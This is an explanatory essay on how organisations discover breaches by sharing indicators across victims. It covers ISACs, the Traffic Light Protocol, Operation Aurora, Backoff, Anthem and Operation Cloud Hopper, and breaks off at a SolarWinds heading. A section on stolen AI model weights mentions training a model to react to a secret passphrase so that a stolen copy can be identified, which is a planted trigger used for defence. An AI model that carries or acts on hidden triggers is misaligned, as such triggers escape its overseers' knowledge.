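# Threat-Information Sharing and Cross-Victim Correlation as Ways of Discovering Breaches

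## How evidence from one victim reveals an intrusion at another

In cross-victim correlation, one organisation finds an attacker in its network and shares the traces, and a second organisation discovers its own break-in by finding the same traces in its records. This works because attackers rarely go after a single target. A spy agency that wants one aircraft maker's designs will probably also want those of its suppliers and rivals, and it saves effort by using the same tools and servers against all of them. The organisations that one campaign compromises are called its victim set. A member that notices the attacker seldom knows who the other members are, so it has to share its evidence and let each recipient check its own records.

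Many victims learn of a break-in from somebody else. *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) covers the investigations that Mandiant, a security firm within Google, carried out in 2025. The victim found the first evidence itself in 52% of them, an outside party told the victim in 34% (down from 43% the year before), and the attacker did so in the other 14%, for example in a ransom demand. The 34% is a poor measure of cross-victim correlation because it includes cases where police came across stolen files by some other means, and excludes cases where a company caught the intruder itself using a clue from another victim. None of the figures covers intrusions that nobody has found.

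### Indicators and techniques

Victims mostly exchange indicators of compromise (indicators for short), which are traces of an attack that others can search for. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, gives as examples a suspicious domain name, the subject line of a malicious email, the hash of a malicious file and the internet (IP) address of a command-and-control server. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file's contents. Identical files have identical hashes, and changing a single character changes the hash. A command-and-control server is the machine from which an attacker directs malware inside a victim's network. The malware has to contact that server to get its instructions, which leaves records.

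Victims can also describe the attacker's techniques (formally, tactics, techniques and procedures), including which weaknesses it exploits to get in, which tools it brings and the order in which it acts. An attacker can replace a domain name in minutes, but changing its techniques takes longer. Techniques are also harder for defenders to search for. A defender can easily search a log for a domain name, but many administrators log in and copy files at night, so an attacker who does the same with a real administrator's password is hard to distinguish from them.

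### An invented case

Suppose firm A makes marine engines and firm B runs ports. On 20 May an administrator at A notices a server sending a little data outside the company every six hours. A's security team disconnects the server, finds an unfamiliar program on it and runs a copy on an isolated machine to see what it does. The program looks up a domain name and connects to the address it gets back, which is the address of the attacker's command-and-control server. The team has three indicators: the program's hash, the domain name and the server's address. It sends them the same day to several firms it trusts, including B.

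B has noticed nothing wrong. On 21 May its staff search for the hash and the address and find neither, so they search for the domain. To reach a named site, a computer first queries a DNS server, which looks up the site's numerical address. B logs the time and source of each query and keeps the log for 90 days. The log shows that one machine in the engineering department has looked up the domain found at A every six hours since 20 February.

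The hash did not match because the attacker had built a slightly different copy of the program for B. The address did not appear in B's firewall logs because the firewall logs only connections it blocks, and it had let these through. Only the domain matched, because the attacker had reused it and B had recorded it.

A match is only a lead, because the domain might belong to an innocent site that the attacker hijacked temporarily, or a curious employee might have typed it in. So B's team examines the machine, finds the program, and extracts a second domain that A's copy did not contain. B sends this domain to A, which searches again and finds another infected server. Johnson and colleagues call this process enrichment, in which observations that look unrelated become more useful when organisations compare them.

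The attacker broke into B on 10 January, but B's log begins on 20 February, so its earliest evidence of the attacker is from that day. B can conclude only that the break-in happened on or before 20 February.

Much of the writing on threat sharing is about preventing breaches. If A detects an attacker's domain, for example, B can block it before the attacker arrives. Johnson and colleagues credit Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security with the slogan that one organisation's detection should become another's prevention. Their handbook also recommends searching old logs for shared indicators to identify systems that an attacker may already have compromised. This second use is how sharing leads to the discovery of breaches, and its requirements differ from those of prevention.

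### Five conditions for success

B found its intruder because five things went right.

1. **Another victim detects the attacker.** Somebody has to be first, and has to manage it without help. Against spies this is hard. In the espionage cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the attacker had a median of 122 days inside before anyone noticed, against 14 days across all cases. Victims also tend to be blind in the same places. Attackers increasingly settle on network appliances and on hypervisors (the software that runs many virtual computers on one machine), where standard monitoring tools do not work, so an attacker who is invisible at B may well be invisible at A.

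2. **The attacker reused something.** With a fresh domain for each victim, B's search would have failed three times out of three. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, warns that fixed indicators alone no longer suffice, because attackers now change their infrastructure so quickly.

3. **The victim shares the evidence in time.** For prevention, that means before the attacker arrives. For discovery the deadline is later: the evidence must come before the recipient's records expire and, if it is to limit the damage, before the attacker has finished. A sent its indicators within a day. Company lawyers and executives often restrict what staff may send out, and had A's lawyers taken two months, B's log would have begun in late April.

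4. **The evidence reaches someone able to act.** Johnson and colleagues observe that outside information has value only as far as the recipient is equipped to use it. A small firm may have nobody who can search a DNS log. A large one may receive so many indicators that the important one waits in a queue. Governments add an obstacle of their own when they classify a warning, since many companies employ foreign nationals who cannot get the clearance to read it.

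5. **The recipient still holds records in which to look.** Ninety days is a standard period for keeping logs. Mandiant's cases involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy program that keeps a way into a network open, lasted 393 days on average. If the attacker is still active, 90 days of logs can reveal its presence, though they will not show how it got in or everything it took. An attacker who has already left is another matter. Had B's intruder copied what it wanted in January and gone, the search in May would have come back empty, and B would probably have taken that for good news.

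All five conditions must hold at once, so the chance of discovery is roughly the product of their separate chances, and a single very low one makes discovery unlikely. The conditions also interact. A slow warning can still help a company that keeps its logs for two years, but a company that keeps them for only a month needs its peers to share quickly.

### Four routes from one victim to the next

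The first route is directly between peers or through a body they have set up. Two security chiefs who trust each other can share evidence by telephone. An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is a permanent organisation through which the firms in one industry share threat information. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* describes how members of the information-technology sector's center discuss indicators and techniques in a technical committee and special interest groups, and how the center exchanges intelligence with other sectors' ISACs through a national council. Formal bodies like these usually vet their members and may bind them with confidentiality agreements. They can also pass on a report without naming the victim, which makes victims more willing to speak. But recipients trust an anonymous report less, and cannot tell whether two such reports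 come from different victims or the same one.

Frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable AI models, have a comparable arrangement through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), its member firms signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information, including cyber-threat indicators, and Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have piloted it.

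Governments can also pass evidence from one victim to another. Agencies collect reports from victims, add what they know from their own intelligence work, and publish a joint advisory, which is a public warning with indicators and guidance on searching for the attacker. They regularly issue such advisories about AI companies' problems too. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports on a warning that the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued together in September 2026. It concerned distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of another company's model without stealing the model itself. A company's report to the authorities does not automatically lead to an advisory, and B won't hear of the report if the authority merely files it. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing, which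 runs in all directions, from incident reporting, which typically runs only from industry to an authority.

In public disclosure, A or the security firm it hired publishes the indicators for anyone to use, without an intermediary. This reaches companies that nobody would have thought to warn, but it also reaches the attacker, who can drop the domain the same day. That is a serious drawback for prevention. It matters less for discovery, because abandoning a domain does not remove it from B's old DNS logs. The attacker would have to get at the logs themselves, which Mandiant has seen some attackers do.

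The remaining route is through a provider with many customers. Security and cloud companies collect telemetry, meaning records of activity on their customers' systems. If A and B use the same provider, it can search all its customers' records for the domain from A's case and call B if the domain appears in B's. B need not belong to a sharing body or have staff who read advisories. But a provider can search only what its products record, and the appliances and hypervisors that spies now favor often record very little.

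### The Traffic Light Protocol

Anyone who passes on evidence must also decide how widely the recipients may share it. The usual tool is the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that the sender puts on a message. According to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*, the National Infrastructure Security Co-ordination Center, a British government body, established it in 1999. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, took the lead in standardising it in 2015 and has treated version 2.0 as authoritative since August 2022. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines four labels, one of which has a stricter form.

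| Label | Who may have the information | What B could do with A's domain name |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who received it | The person who heard it may tell nobody, including colleagues who run the logs |
| AMBER+STRICT | The recipient's organisation, where people need to know | Search its own logs |
| AMBER | The organisation and its clients, where they need to know | Also warn clients whose security it looks after |
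| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but no public channels | Also tell other ports |
| CLEAR | Anyone | Publish it |

The two forms of AMBER differ most for a managed service provider, a company that runs IT systems for many clients and has access to their networks. Under the strict form, the provider may check its own machines but may not alert clients whose networks the attacker is moving through. A recipient who wants to share more widely than the label allows must ask the source for explicit permission, and logs expire during the days spent waiting for an answer.

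The Traffic Light Protocol is not a formal classification scheme, and it depends on recipients keeping their word. FIRST suggests RED for information that nobody can act on without significant risk to the privacy, reputation or operations of those involved. A company that has just discovered a break-in is likely to think this describes its own case, but a more restrictive label means fewer organizations will search their logs.

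### Why this matters for stolen model weights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy can run the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that a thief could strip out the safeguards and redistribute the modified model. But the theft leaves the original weights in place, so the developer's service keeps running and no customer complains.

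Other kinds of theft often come to light afterwards, when a ransom note arrives or stolen card numbers turn up for sale. Stolen weights could also come to light if the thief were careless or wanted attention. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, argues that a developer could easily recognise its own model if a state released it or sold access to it. For example, the developer might have trained the model to react to a secret passphrase, which it could then try. But a state has diplomatic reasons to hide such a theft, and Banerjee sees decent value in stealing an unreleased model, which the thief could use for its own AI research. If the model ran only in a closed government data centre, no outsider could test it with a passphrase, and there would be no outward sign of the theft unless someone defected or counter-espionage succeeded.

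According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed and publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. This is only weak evidence that no weights have been stolen, because a theft by a competent state would probably leave the same public record. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 that put both companies' security at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale from the research institute RAND. Level 3 should keep out criminal gangs, but stopping states takes level 4 or 5. Anthropic disputes the assessments, which it says RAND made without access to its internal systems. However, Anthropic's own risk report from August 2026 placed state attackers who use novel chains of unknown software flaws outside the scope of its current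 safeguards, and said that no frontier developer meets the bar of defending against them.

A developer whose own monitoring misses such an attacker is in firm B's position. Its best remaining chance of learning about the theft is for someone at a rival, a supplier or a company with no connection to AI to notice the same attacker in their own systems.

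## Sector bodies and the first chains of discovery, 1998 to 2015

In May 1998, President Clinton issued Presidential Decision Directive 63, which made a permanent body for sharing threat information between companies part of US policy. The directive concerned critical infrastructure, the systems that the economy and the government cannot run without, such as power, banking and telecommunications. Private companies owned most of these systems, so the government depended on them to report attacks. In a white paper on the directive, the Clinton Administration (1998) proposed that the owners set up an information sharing and analysis center. It would gather companies' reports of vulnerabilities, threats, intrusions and anomalies, remove sensitive details, and pass the results to the industry and to a warning center at the FBI.

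Officials could encourage companies to take part but not compel them, and the companies would design the center themselves. The administration suggested borrowing features from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. The new center would have technical experts, keep statistics and old reports, and have no power to regulate or prosecute. Such a center might reveal hidden intrusions in the same way that a health agency detects outbreaks. An agency that hears of the same strange pneumonia in five cities can recognize an outbreak that a doctor couldn't identify from a single case, and it can then tell other doctors what to look for.

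The administration described a single center, but each industry set up its own. The financial sector opened its center in October 1999. The telecommunications industry gave the job to a body it had run jointly with the government since 1984, and in January 2001 nineteen technology companies announced the fourth center, according to Nextgov's *IT firms unite to share security info* (2001).

### Inside the financial sector's center

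The Financial Services ISAC (FS-ISAC) relied on anonymity to persuade competitors to tell one another about their failures. Wentworth (2000), in *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, describes the procedure from the center's own documents. A member submitted a report to a secure online database, which checked that the sender was authorized but concealed the sender's name. Analysts assessed the problem's severity and looked for patterns across reports that might point to a coordinated attack. Other members could then read the results. The center also kept its membership list secret and admitted no government agencies. Because the telecommunications center admitted agencies, its members had to worry that someone could obtain their reports through a public-records request.

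FS-ISAC still promises never to attribute data to a member without permission. It says its alerts describe the threat, state its severity and recommend solutions. The description does not mention traces to search for, which a company would need to find an intruder already in its network.

According to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2003), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, the center had 61 members by January 2003 and staff on watch day and night. By the center's own count, its members held over 90 percent of the industry's assets. The report also describes an early success in 2000, when the center alerted its members to the ILOVEYOU virus several hours before the FBI's center knew about it. But ILOVEYOU spread openly by email and its victims soon knew they had it, so the center only had to be quick, whereas finding a hidden spy would have been harder.

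Information also flowed mostly one way. As of April 2001, FS-ISAC had received warnings from the FBI's center but had shared nothing in return, which GAO attributes to incompatible reporting systems and concerns about confidentiality. The two signed a sharing agreement by June 2002. That November, Congress exempted infrastructure information that companies volunteered to the new Department of Homeland Security from public-records requests. Congress addressed companies' legal concerns again in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. FS-ISAC had grown to about 7,000 member organisations by 2018, its chief executive told the Senate (Nelson, 2018).

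### Operation Aurora, January 2010

On 12 January 2010 Google disclosed in *A new approach to China* (2010) that in mid-December it had detected an attack from China that stole some of its intellectual property. Google said the attackers had also targeted at least twenty other large companies, in businesses from finance to chemicals, and that it was notifying them. The campaign became known as Operation Aurora.

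Google did not explain how it knew about the others. Two days later, The New York Times' *After Google's Stand on China, U.S. Treads Lightly* (2010) reported, citing a government consultant who had talked to the investigators, that Google's engineers had got into a computer in Taiwan they suspected was the source of the attacks. There they saw evidence of attacks on at least 33 other companies, including Adobe, the defense contractor Northrop Grumman and the network-equipment maker Juniper. Computerwoche's *More than 100 companies targeted by Google hackers* likewise reports that investigators identified 34 hacked companies by examining a single command-and-control server.

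In the invented case, Firm A knew the address of the attacker's server but not what was on it. A server that directs malware in many networks communicates with all of them, so anyone who can look inside it may be able to identify some of the victims. This is how Google could approach companies by name, and it notified over 30 of them, according to Stamos (2010) in *"Aurora" Response Recommendations*. However, few victims have engineers who can get into an attacker's machine, and a company that tries risks breaking the law.

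Security experts and staff from the compromised companies afterwards set up informal discussion lists to compare indicators, and Computerwoche reports that the number of known control servers kept growing. Within about a month, researchers had found another 68 servers. Alex Stamos, a partner at the security firm iSEC Partners, estimated that the attackers had gone after more than 100 companies, though he acknowledged in his paper that it was difficult to tell how closely the additional cases were related. By then the malware had been in use for at least 18 months, and the security industry had not known of it until Google found it.

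Few of the companies disclosed that they had been attacked. Adobe did so on the same day as Google, in a statement that Threatpost (2010) reproduced. Adobe said it had known since 2 January of a coordinated attack on itself and other companies, but it did not say how it had found out. Google had been investigating for two or three weeks by 2 January, so it may have alerted Adobe, or Adobe may have detected the intruders itself. The web-hosting company Rackspace followed with a blog post. Dark Reading's *Other Targets In Google Cyber Attack Surface* adds that Symantec and Juniper acknowledged being targets, whereas The New York Times reported only that they were investigating whether they had been attacked. According to CRN's *Intel, Like Google, Victim Of 'Sophisticated' January Attack*, Intel's annual filing disclosed an attack from around the same time, but Intel saw no evidence of a connection.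 Later counts of who came forward differ. McDonald (2010), in *Google complaint highlights China-based hacking*, lists only Adobe and Rackspace, and NDTV (2013) lists only Adobe and Intel.

Walker (2022), Google's president of global affairs, recalled that the other companies either had not discovered the attacks or had not wanted to disclose them. For a company that had not discovered them, Google's message would have been the first sign of the intruder. Outsiders can't tell which companies already knew, so the number of breaches that Google's warnings revealed is unknown. Walker also cautions against relying too heavily on information sharing. Google's network had strong outer defenses but weak inner ones, and the company concluded that it had to rebuild the network.

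The technology industry's ISAC was nine years old by January 2010. Neither Google's announcement nor The New York Times' account mentions it.

### Backoff and The UPS Store, 2014

In 2014, the security firm Trustwave, working with the US Secret Service, discovered Backoff, malware that steals card data from shops' payment systems. Trustwave put the number of affected businesses at 600, according to eWEEK's *UPS Discloses Data Breach That Went Undetected for Months*. Koenig (2014) reports in *UPS says 51 retail stores breached by malware* that the Department of Homeland Security sent a bulletin to retailers on 31 July, including the parcel company UPS.

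The UPS Store (2014), a chain of franchised shops, said in a public statement that after receiving the bulletin it hired a security firm and reviewed its own systems and those of its franchisees. It found that 51 of its 4,470 locations had malware that the bulletin had identified and current antivirus software did not recognise. The infected shops were in 24 states. Koenig puts the damage at about 100,000 transactions between 20 January and 11 August. The thieves had therefore been active for more than six months when the bulletin arrived, and the exposure ended eleven days later.

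The company said it received the bulletin, then searched its systems and found the malware the bulletin described. Evidence of cross-victim correlation is rarely this direct. The company did not name the malware. SecurityWeek considered it likely to be Backoff, but the bulletin led to the discovery whether or not that was correct.

It helped that the thieves, who profited from volume, had used the same program in many shops, so a description of it from one victim's system could be used to search the next. The UPS Store also had a head office that could pay for a search of thousands of small shops. A franchisee on its own might never have read a federal bulletin or hired investigators.

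It is harder to say how often such bulletins work. The UPS Store's success is public because the company notified its customers. Many other retailers received the same bulletin, but any that ignored it, or searched and found nothing, had nothing to announce.

### Anthem and the other health insurers, 2015

When Anthem, one of the largest US health insurers, was breached, the FBI had already sent the health sector two warnings within a few months, according to Dissent (2015) in *Health insurance giant Anthem Blue Cross and Blue Shield discloses breach*. The second came after the hospital company Community Health Systems disclosed the theft of 4.5 million patients' information. Anthem discovered its own intruders in late January 2015 and announced the breach on 4 February. This sequence does not show that the FBI's warnings prompted the discovery.

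Anthem quickly shared its evidence by two routes, according to Dark Reading's *How Anthem Shared Key Markers Of Its Cyberattack*. It gave file hashes, IP addresses and the attackers' email addresses to HITRUST, a health-industry group that runs an automated exchange for such data. Within an hour, HITRUST had put these indicators on the exchange without Anthem's name and sent them to government agencies. Anthem did not belong to the sector's ISAC, the NH-ISAC, which heard about the attack from its members the morning after the announcement. The NH-ISAC confirmed the indicators with Anthem, then sent them to its members and other sectors' ISACs. HITRUST said that only it had the complete set.

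HITRUST announced that no other organisation had found the indicators, concluded that the attackers had targeted one specific organisation, and decided against a broad industry alert. The NH-ISAC also had no sign of other victims among its members. But several security experts told Dark Reading that if the attackers were Chinese spies, there would be more victims.

Three more insurers announced breaches in 2015. Premera did so in mid-March (NAIC, *Cybersecurity Breaches*, 2015), CareFirst on 20 May, and Excellus later in the year. Krebs on Security (2015) pointed to clues linking the CareFirst breach to the same state-sponsored Chinese attackers whom investigators suspected at Anthem and Premera.

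It is tempting to read this as a chain in which each insurer found its intruder because of the last, but the dates support much less than that:

- **Premera** went public about six weeks after Anthem. Companies usually announce a breach some time after finding it, so Premera may have found its intruders before it had heard of Anthem's.
- **CareFirst** went public fifteen weeks after Anthem, which left ample time for a search prompted by the earlier cases. The clues about a common attacker explain why CareFirst had an intruder, but not why it looked for one.
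- **Excellus** had longer still to learn from the others. A later date makes their influence more plausible without establishing it.

A company's own statement that an outside warning led it to search, like The UPS Store's, would document the trigger but still leave open what kind of warning it was. A board that hears similar companies have been hit can decide to pay for a thorough examination, which may find an intruder that matches none of the shared indicators.

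The attackers' habits suggest why searches for Anthem's indicators found nothing. Krebs on Security describes a malware campaign that used domain names imitating Anthem's. Such domains would be of little use against Premera, so the attackers had good reason to set up new ones for each target. Every insurer could still have searched for domains imitating its own name. The malware's digital signature was another durable trace, because programs with different hashes can be signed with the same certificate. Krebs on Security (2015) had reported in February that the attackers used a certificate issued to a company called DTOPTOOLZ, which security firms associated with a Chinese espionage group known as Deep Panda. The searches may also have found nothing simply because they covered only organisations that received the indicators, looked for them and still had the relevant records.

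### What the discoveries depended on

In all three cases one attacker, or at least one piece of malware, had reached many organizations. The retailers used similar payment systems and the insurers held similar records, so one victim's experience was relevant to the others. Aurora's targets had less in common, and a center serving a single industry would have covered only some of them. Google and the Department of Homeland Security could both offer specific information. Google could tell a company that it was on the list of victims, and the department could describe the malware to look for. The UPS Store then paid for a search without knowing whether it would find anything.

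Few documented breaches were discovered through an ISAC. Google credits its own investigation, and The UPS Store credits a government bulletin, to which a sector body may have contributed. The NH-ISAC's role in the Anthem case is better documented, but it distributed indicators that its members then failed to find. The lack of documented cases is weaker evidence against ISACs than it seems, because a center that promises its members anonymity cannot easily publicize that one of its alerts exposed a break-in at a member bank.

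## Operation Cloud Hopper and the managed service providers, 2016 to 2019

The health insurers that announced breaches in 2015 ran separate networks, so an attacker had to break into each one. But an attacker who controls a managed service provider's accounts can also enter its clients' networks. A Chinese espionage group that researchers call APT10 was exploiting this access by about 2014. The consulting and accounting firm PwC and the British defense company BAE Systems exposed the campaign in April 2017 and named it Operation Cloud Hopper.

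In December 2018, US prosecutors announced charges against two Chinese men for hacking with the group. The prosecutors said the group acted in association with China's Ministry of State Security. The Chinese government denies involvement.

### From the provider to the client and out again

According to PwC and BAE Systems' *Operation Cloud Hopper* (2017) and the indictment, U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong* (2018), an attack usually went like this:

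1. APT10 broke into the provider, typically by sending an employee an email with an attachment that installed malware.
2. It put remote-control programs, such as one called PlugX, on the provider's computers and stole administrators' passwords.
3. With those passwords it logged in to clients' computers, just as the provider's staff did every day. It could take over a client's machine without first installing malware there.
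4. It looked for valuable files and packed them into compressed archives, which it often hid in the Recycle Bin.
5. It copied the archives to the provider or to another victim's network, collected them from there, and usually deleted the stolen files from the machines it had used.

A client had little chance of noticing the intrusion, because the login used a valid password and came from the provider's address, and the stolen files went to a company the client constantly exchanged data with. In *Ghosts in the Clouds*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, Barry and Volz (2019) quote Orin Paliwoda, an FBI agent on the case, as saying the intruders "basically look like any other traffic".

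When APT10 moved one client's files through a second client's network, it also scattered the evidence. The first client's logs showed a transfer to an ordinary company, which a search for the attacker's own servers would miss, and the best evidence of the theft was on the second client's machines. One company found that it was storing data from at least five others.

### A one-off that recurred

Kris McConkey, who led PwC's investigators in London, came across the campaign in early 2016 during a routine security audit of an international consulting firm. According to Barry and Volz, his team first thought the attack was an unusual one-off because the intruders had come in through the firm's cloud provider. The team then saw the same pattern at other clients.

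In the first case, the investigators found plenty of traces of the intruders but no point of entry. They watched the intruders quietly instead of evicting them at once. PwC recalls that the investigators understood how the intruders had got in only when the intruders tried to send stolen data out through the client's service provider. After that, the investigators knew what to look for elsewhere.

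The first match was therefore on a technique, which someone with only a list of domains and hashes might have missed. Investigators who had worked out the route in one network could recognise it in the next. PwC could make the comparison because it was working for several of the victims, so they did not have to decide to share anything with each other. McConkey still could not name the victims in 2019 because of nondisclosure agreements.

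But PwC could see only its own clients. BAE Systems had been investigating intrusions at several major providers since late 2016. Both firms belonged to a British government scheme for companies that respond to cyber incidents, and they used it to pool their findings. They also shared evidence with other security firms and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and worked with the NCSC to notify providers, known victims and authorities in other countries. Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's head, said in the NCSC's *Advice on managing enterprise security published after major cyber campaign detected* (2017) that without these partners the NCSC could not have uncovered the scale of the campaign as quickly. Martin was praising an arrangement that the NCSC ran, but the claim is plausible because each firm had cases that the other lacked.

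In early 2017 security firms, infected providers and dozens of victims tried to evict APT10. According to Barry and Volz, they planted fake calendar entries in victims' systems to suggest that IT executives would be away for a weekend. Then, outside the group's usual working hours, they cut off its access. The group soon returned with new targets, including IBM.

### How the investigators linked the domains

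Prosecutors counted about 1,300 domains that APT10 registered for the campaign against providers, plenty to spread across its victims. Most of the known domains used dynamic DNS, a service that lets a domain's owner point it at a new IP address at any time. The malware contained only the domain name, so the group could switch servers without touching the infected computers, and a firewall that blocked the old address no longer stopped the malware from connecting.

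This flexibility left a trail because the group reused addresses. Suppose investigators find a domain at one client and look up the addresses it has pointed to. If a second domain pointed to one of those addresses at around the same time, the same people may well run both. The investigators can then search for the second domain at every other client, including those where the first never appeared.

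PwC and BAE Systems applied this reasoning until they had thousands of indicators, too many to draw on one chart. Some of the links led from new control servers to older ones that the security firm FireEye had described in 2014, so the investigators could apply years of earlier research on the group to the new cases. Prosecutors later found that some of the registrations also came from accounts the group had opened as early as 2010.

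Shared hosting is not proof, since unrelated customers of a hosting company can have the same address. In its post on the campaign, BAE Systems (2017) claimed only a "reasonable" overlap in timing. The joint report rates it "highly likely" (defined as a probability of 76 to 90 percent) that one party ran all these domains. In February 2017 Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, also used overlaps in infrastructure to link a new malware family in attacks on Japanese organisations to APT10, and considered them its strongest evidence.

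Governments then distributed the pooled indicators. PwC and BAE Systems gave theirs to the NCSC, which offered technical advice to British industry on a members' platform. On 27 April the US government's cybersecurity center, NCCIC, released *Intrusions Affecting Multiple Victims Across Multiple Sectors* (2017), an alert with indicators from nine documents by companies and agencies in several countries. The alert was labeled WHITE (now CLEAR) under the Traffic Light Protocol, so anyone could use it. NCCIC cautioned that some indicators might also match legitimate traffic.

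### An Australian client and the change of tools

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's case study *Compromise of an Australian Company via their Managed Service Provider* (2023, first released in 2018) describes an intrusion at the Australian arm of a multinational construction services company. On 19 September 2016 someone logged in to one of the company's servers with its managed service provider's support account, from the provider's own network address. Twenty-five seconds later PlugX was running on the server under the name "Corel Writing Tools Utility". By the end of November the intruder had reached four more machines and copied a database of the company's user accounts and encrypted passwords.

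In March 2017 the ACSC received a report that one of the company's computers contained malware that researchers had already linked to APT10. The agency does not say who sent it. The report may have come from the British investigation, which became public a few weeks later, but the timing is the only evidence for that.

On 25 April, three weeks after PwC and BAE Systems went public, the intruder replaced PlugX on its main machine with a newer program, RedLeaves. The ACSC thinks this may have been a reaction to the publicity. In May the intruder reached servers in another country, and on the 22nd it deleted evidence from the machine it had used most.

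With ninety days of logs, a client in this position that had heard nothing until the public announcement on 4 April could have looked back only to 4 January. On that day, the intruder had "parked" the domain its malware contacted by pointing it at dummy addresses. A search of the firewall's records for the real server's address could easily have found nothing, although a log of DNS queries might still have shown the malware looking up the domain. The ACSC advised the company to keep at least 18 months of logs.

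APT10 had reacted to publicity before. In 2013 FireEye published a detailed report on Poison Ivy, a remote-control program that APT10 and several other Chinese groups were using. APT10 then switched to PlugX, and PwC and BAE Systems consider it highly likely that the report was the reason. In late 2016, after many reports had connected PlugX with China, the group began testing replacements for it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, APT10 also abandoned a set of domains shortly after InfraGard, a partnership between the FBI and US businesses, listed them in February 2007, and it introduced new domains and malware variants after the April 2017 report.

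These changes made later searches harder, an early example of a now general decline in the usefulness of indicators. The group changed its malware after 2013, but it left enough links between its servers for investigators to connect the old operations with the new ones three years later.

### How many victims there were

The known victim set grew with each new account.

| Account | Providers | Clients |
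|---|---|---|
| PwC and BAE Systems, April 2017 | Several, unnamed | No count; potentially thousands within reach |
| U.S. Department of Justice, December 2018 | One, unnamed, as an example | At least 14, unnamed |
| Reuters, June 2019 | Eight, named | More than a dozen identified |
| Barry and Volz, December 2019 | At least a dozen | Hundreds that had dealings with a breached provider |

*Inside the West's failed fight against China's 'Cloud Hopper' hackers* (Stubbs, Menn and Bing, 2019) is the source of the Reuters count of eight providers: Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), IBM, Fujitsu, Tata Consultancy Services, NTT Data, Dimension Data, Computer Sciences Corporation and DXC Technology. Some of these businesses overlap, because DXC was formed in 2017 by merging HPE's services arm with Computer Sciences Corporation. Barry and Volz added the Canadian company CGI and Finland's Tieto. Their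 investigation also dated the start of the campaign earlier, since APT10 had broken into the mining company Rio Tinto through CGI as early as 2013.

APT10 could have reached the hundreds of clients in the last row, but for many of them nobody has shown that it did. The insurer Allianz, for example, said it had found no evidence of the group in its systems. Nobody knows how far the true number of victims exceeds the confirmed number. The Journal reviewed data from the security firm SecurityScorecard showing thousands of IP addresses still in contact with APT10's network between April and mid-November 2019, although one organisation may have many addresses.

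Most of the names in these accounts came from journalists who had obtained internal documents and talked to investigators. The prosecutors named no victims, and few victims came forward. A company that learns its provider was a victim has a specific reason to search its own network. Clients of the newly named providers learned this from a newspaper, two years or more after the security firms had made the campaign public.

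### What the providers told their clients

A breached provider is both a victim and a way into its clients' systems. It has records from all its clients, so it is better placed than anyone to tell them what happened, but telling them means admitting that they were harmed through its systems. Stubbs and colleagues found that providers withheld information from clients the intruders had reached because they feared liability and bad press. Investigators told Barry and Volz that many of the major cloud companies tried to stonewall their clients, and one compared the experience to trying "to pin down quicksand".

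The fullest evidence concerns HPE. Its predecessor, Hewlett Packard, found malicious code on a server in 2012, and outside experts traced the infections back to January 2010 or earlier. Staff repeatedly removed the intruders, who kept coming back. In 2015 the FBI warned the company about infected computers communicating with an outside server, and HPE merged three investigations into one. By late 2016 its staff were telling executives that the intruders might have compromised as many as 224 systems, including those due to move to DXC.

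HPE's clients heard much less. In 2015 investigators found that at least four machines dedicated to Sabre, which runs reservation systems for hotels and airlines, were sending large amounts of data to an outside server. Two former employees told Stubbs and colleagues that management cautioned against telling Sabre everything. In 2016 HPE's lawyers ordered staff on an investigation codenamed White Wolf to share nothing about it outside the project. According to Barry and Volz, the company was so overrun that it did not notice the intruders re-entering customers' networks, even as it gave those customers the all-clear. The intruders had reportedly also compromised HPE's incident-response team and could watch the clean-up as it happened.

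HPE rejects much of this. Its spokesman, Adam Bauer, said it had worked diligently to remedy the intrusions for its customers, and called it "patently false" to suggest that it had not cooperated fully with government authorities. That denial doesn't address the former employees' complaint, which was about clients. HPE did warn some clients. American Airlines said HPE notified it of an incident in 2015, and in early 2017 HPE briefed the shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls after HPE analysts saw a subsidiary's computers connecting to a server that APT10 controlled. Huntington Ingalls says it is confident that nobody breached its data through HPE or DXC.

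There was also a good reason for some of the secrecy. An eviction works best as a surprise, and an intruder who can read a client's email will also read any warning sent there. PwC kept quiet while it watched the group, and the organisers of the 2017 eviction even faked calendars. This justifies delaying a warning until the eviction, but not omitting details afterwards or giving an all-clear that nobody has verified.

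Suspected Chinese spies hacked the Swedish telecoms company Ericsson, an HPE client, five times between 2014 and 2017. In September 2016, during a response codenamed Pinot Noir, Ericsson's own security staff could see that the intruders had got in through its connection to HPE. That finding would have been valuable to HPE's other clients, but HPE was the company that knew who they were. By mid-2017 HPE's executives had a chart of investigations with a codename for each affected customer, including Ericsson, the Brazilian mining company Vale and the Swedish manufacturer SKF. The chart gave them a list of victims, whereas Google's engineers reportedly had to get theirs from an attacker's server in 2010.

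Governments could warn the providers but could not make them pass the warning on to customers. "We asked them to notify their customers," Jeanette Manfra, a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, told Stubbs and colleagues. "We can't force their hand." Some providers became more cooperative under pressure from Western governments. By the end of 2019 the department was rewriting federal contracts to make providers comply with future investigations.

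## SolarWinds: one company's disclosure and the search for the other victims, 2020 to 2021

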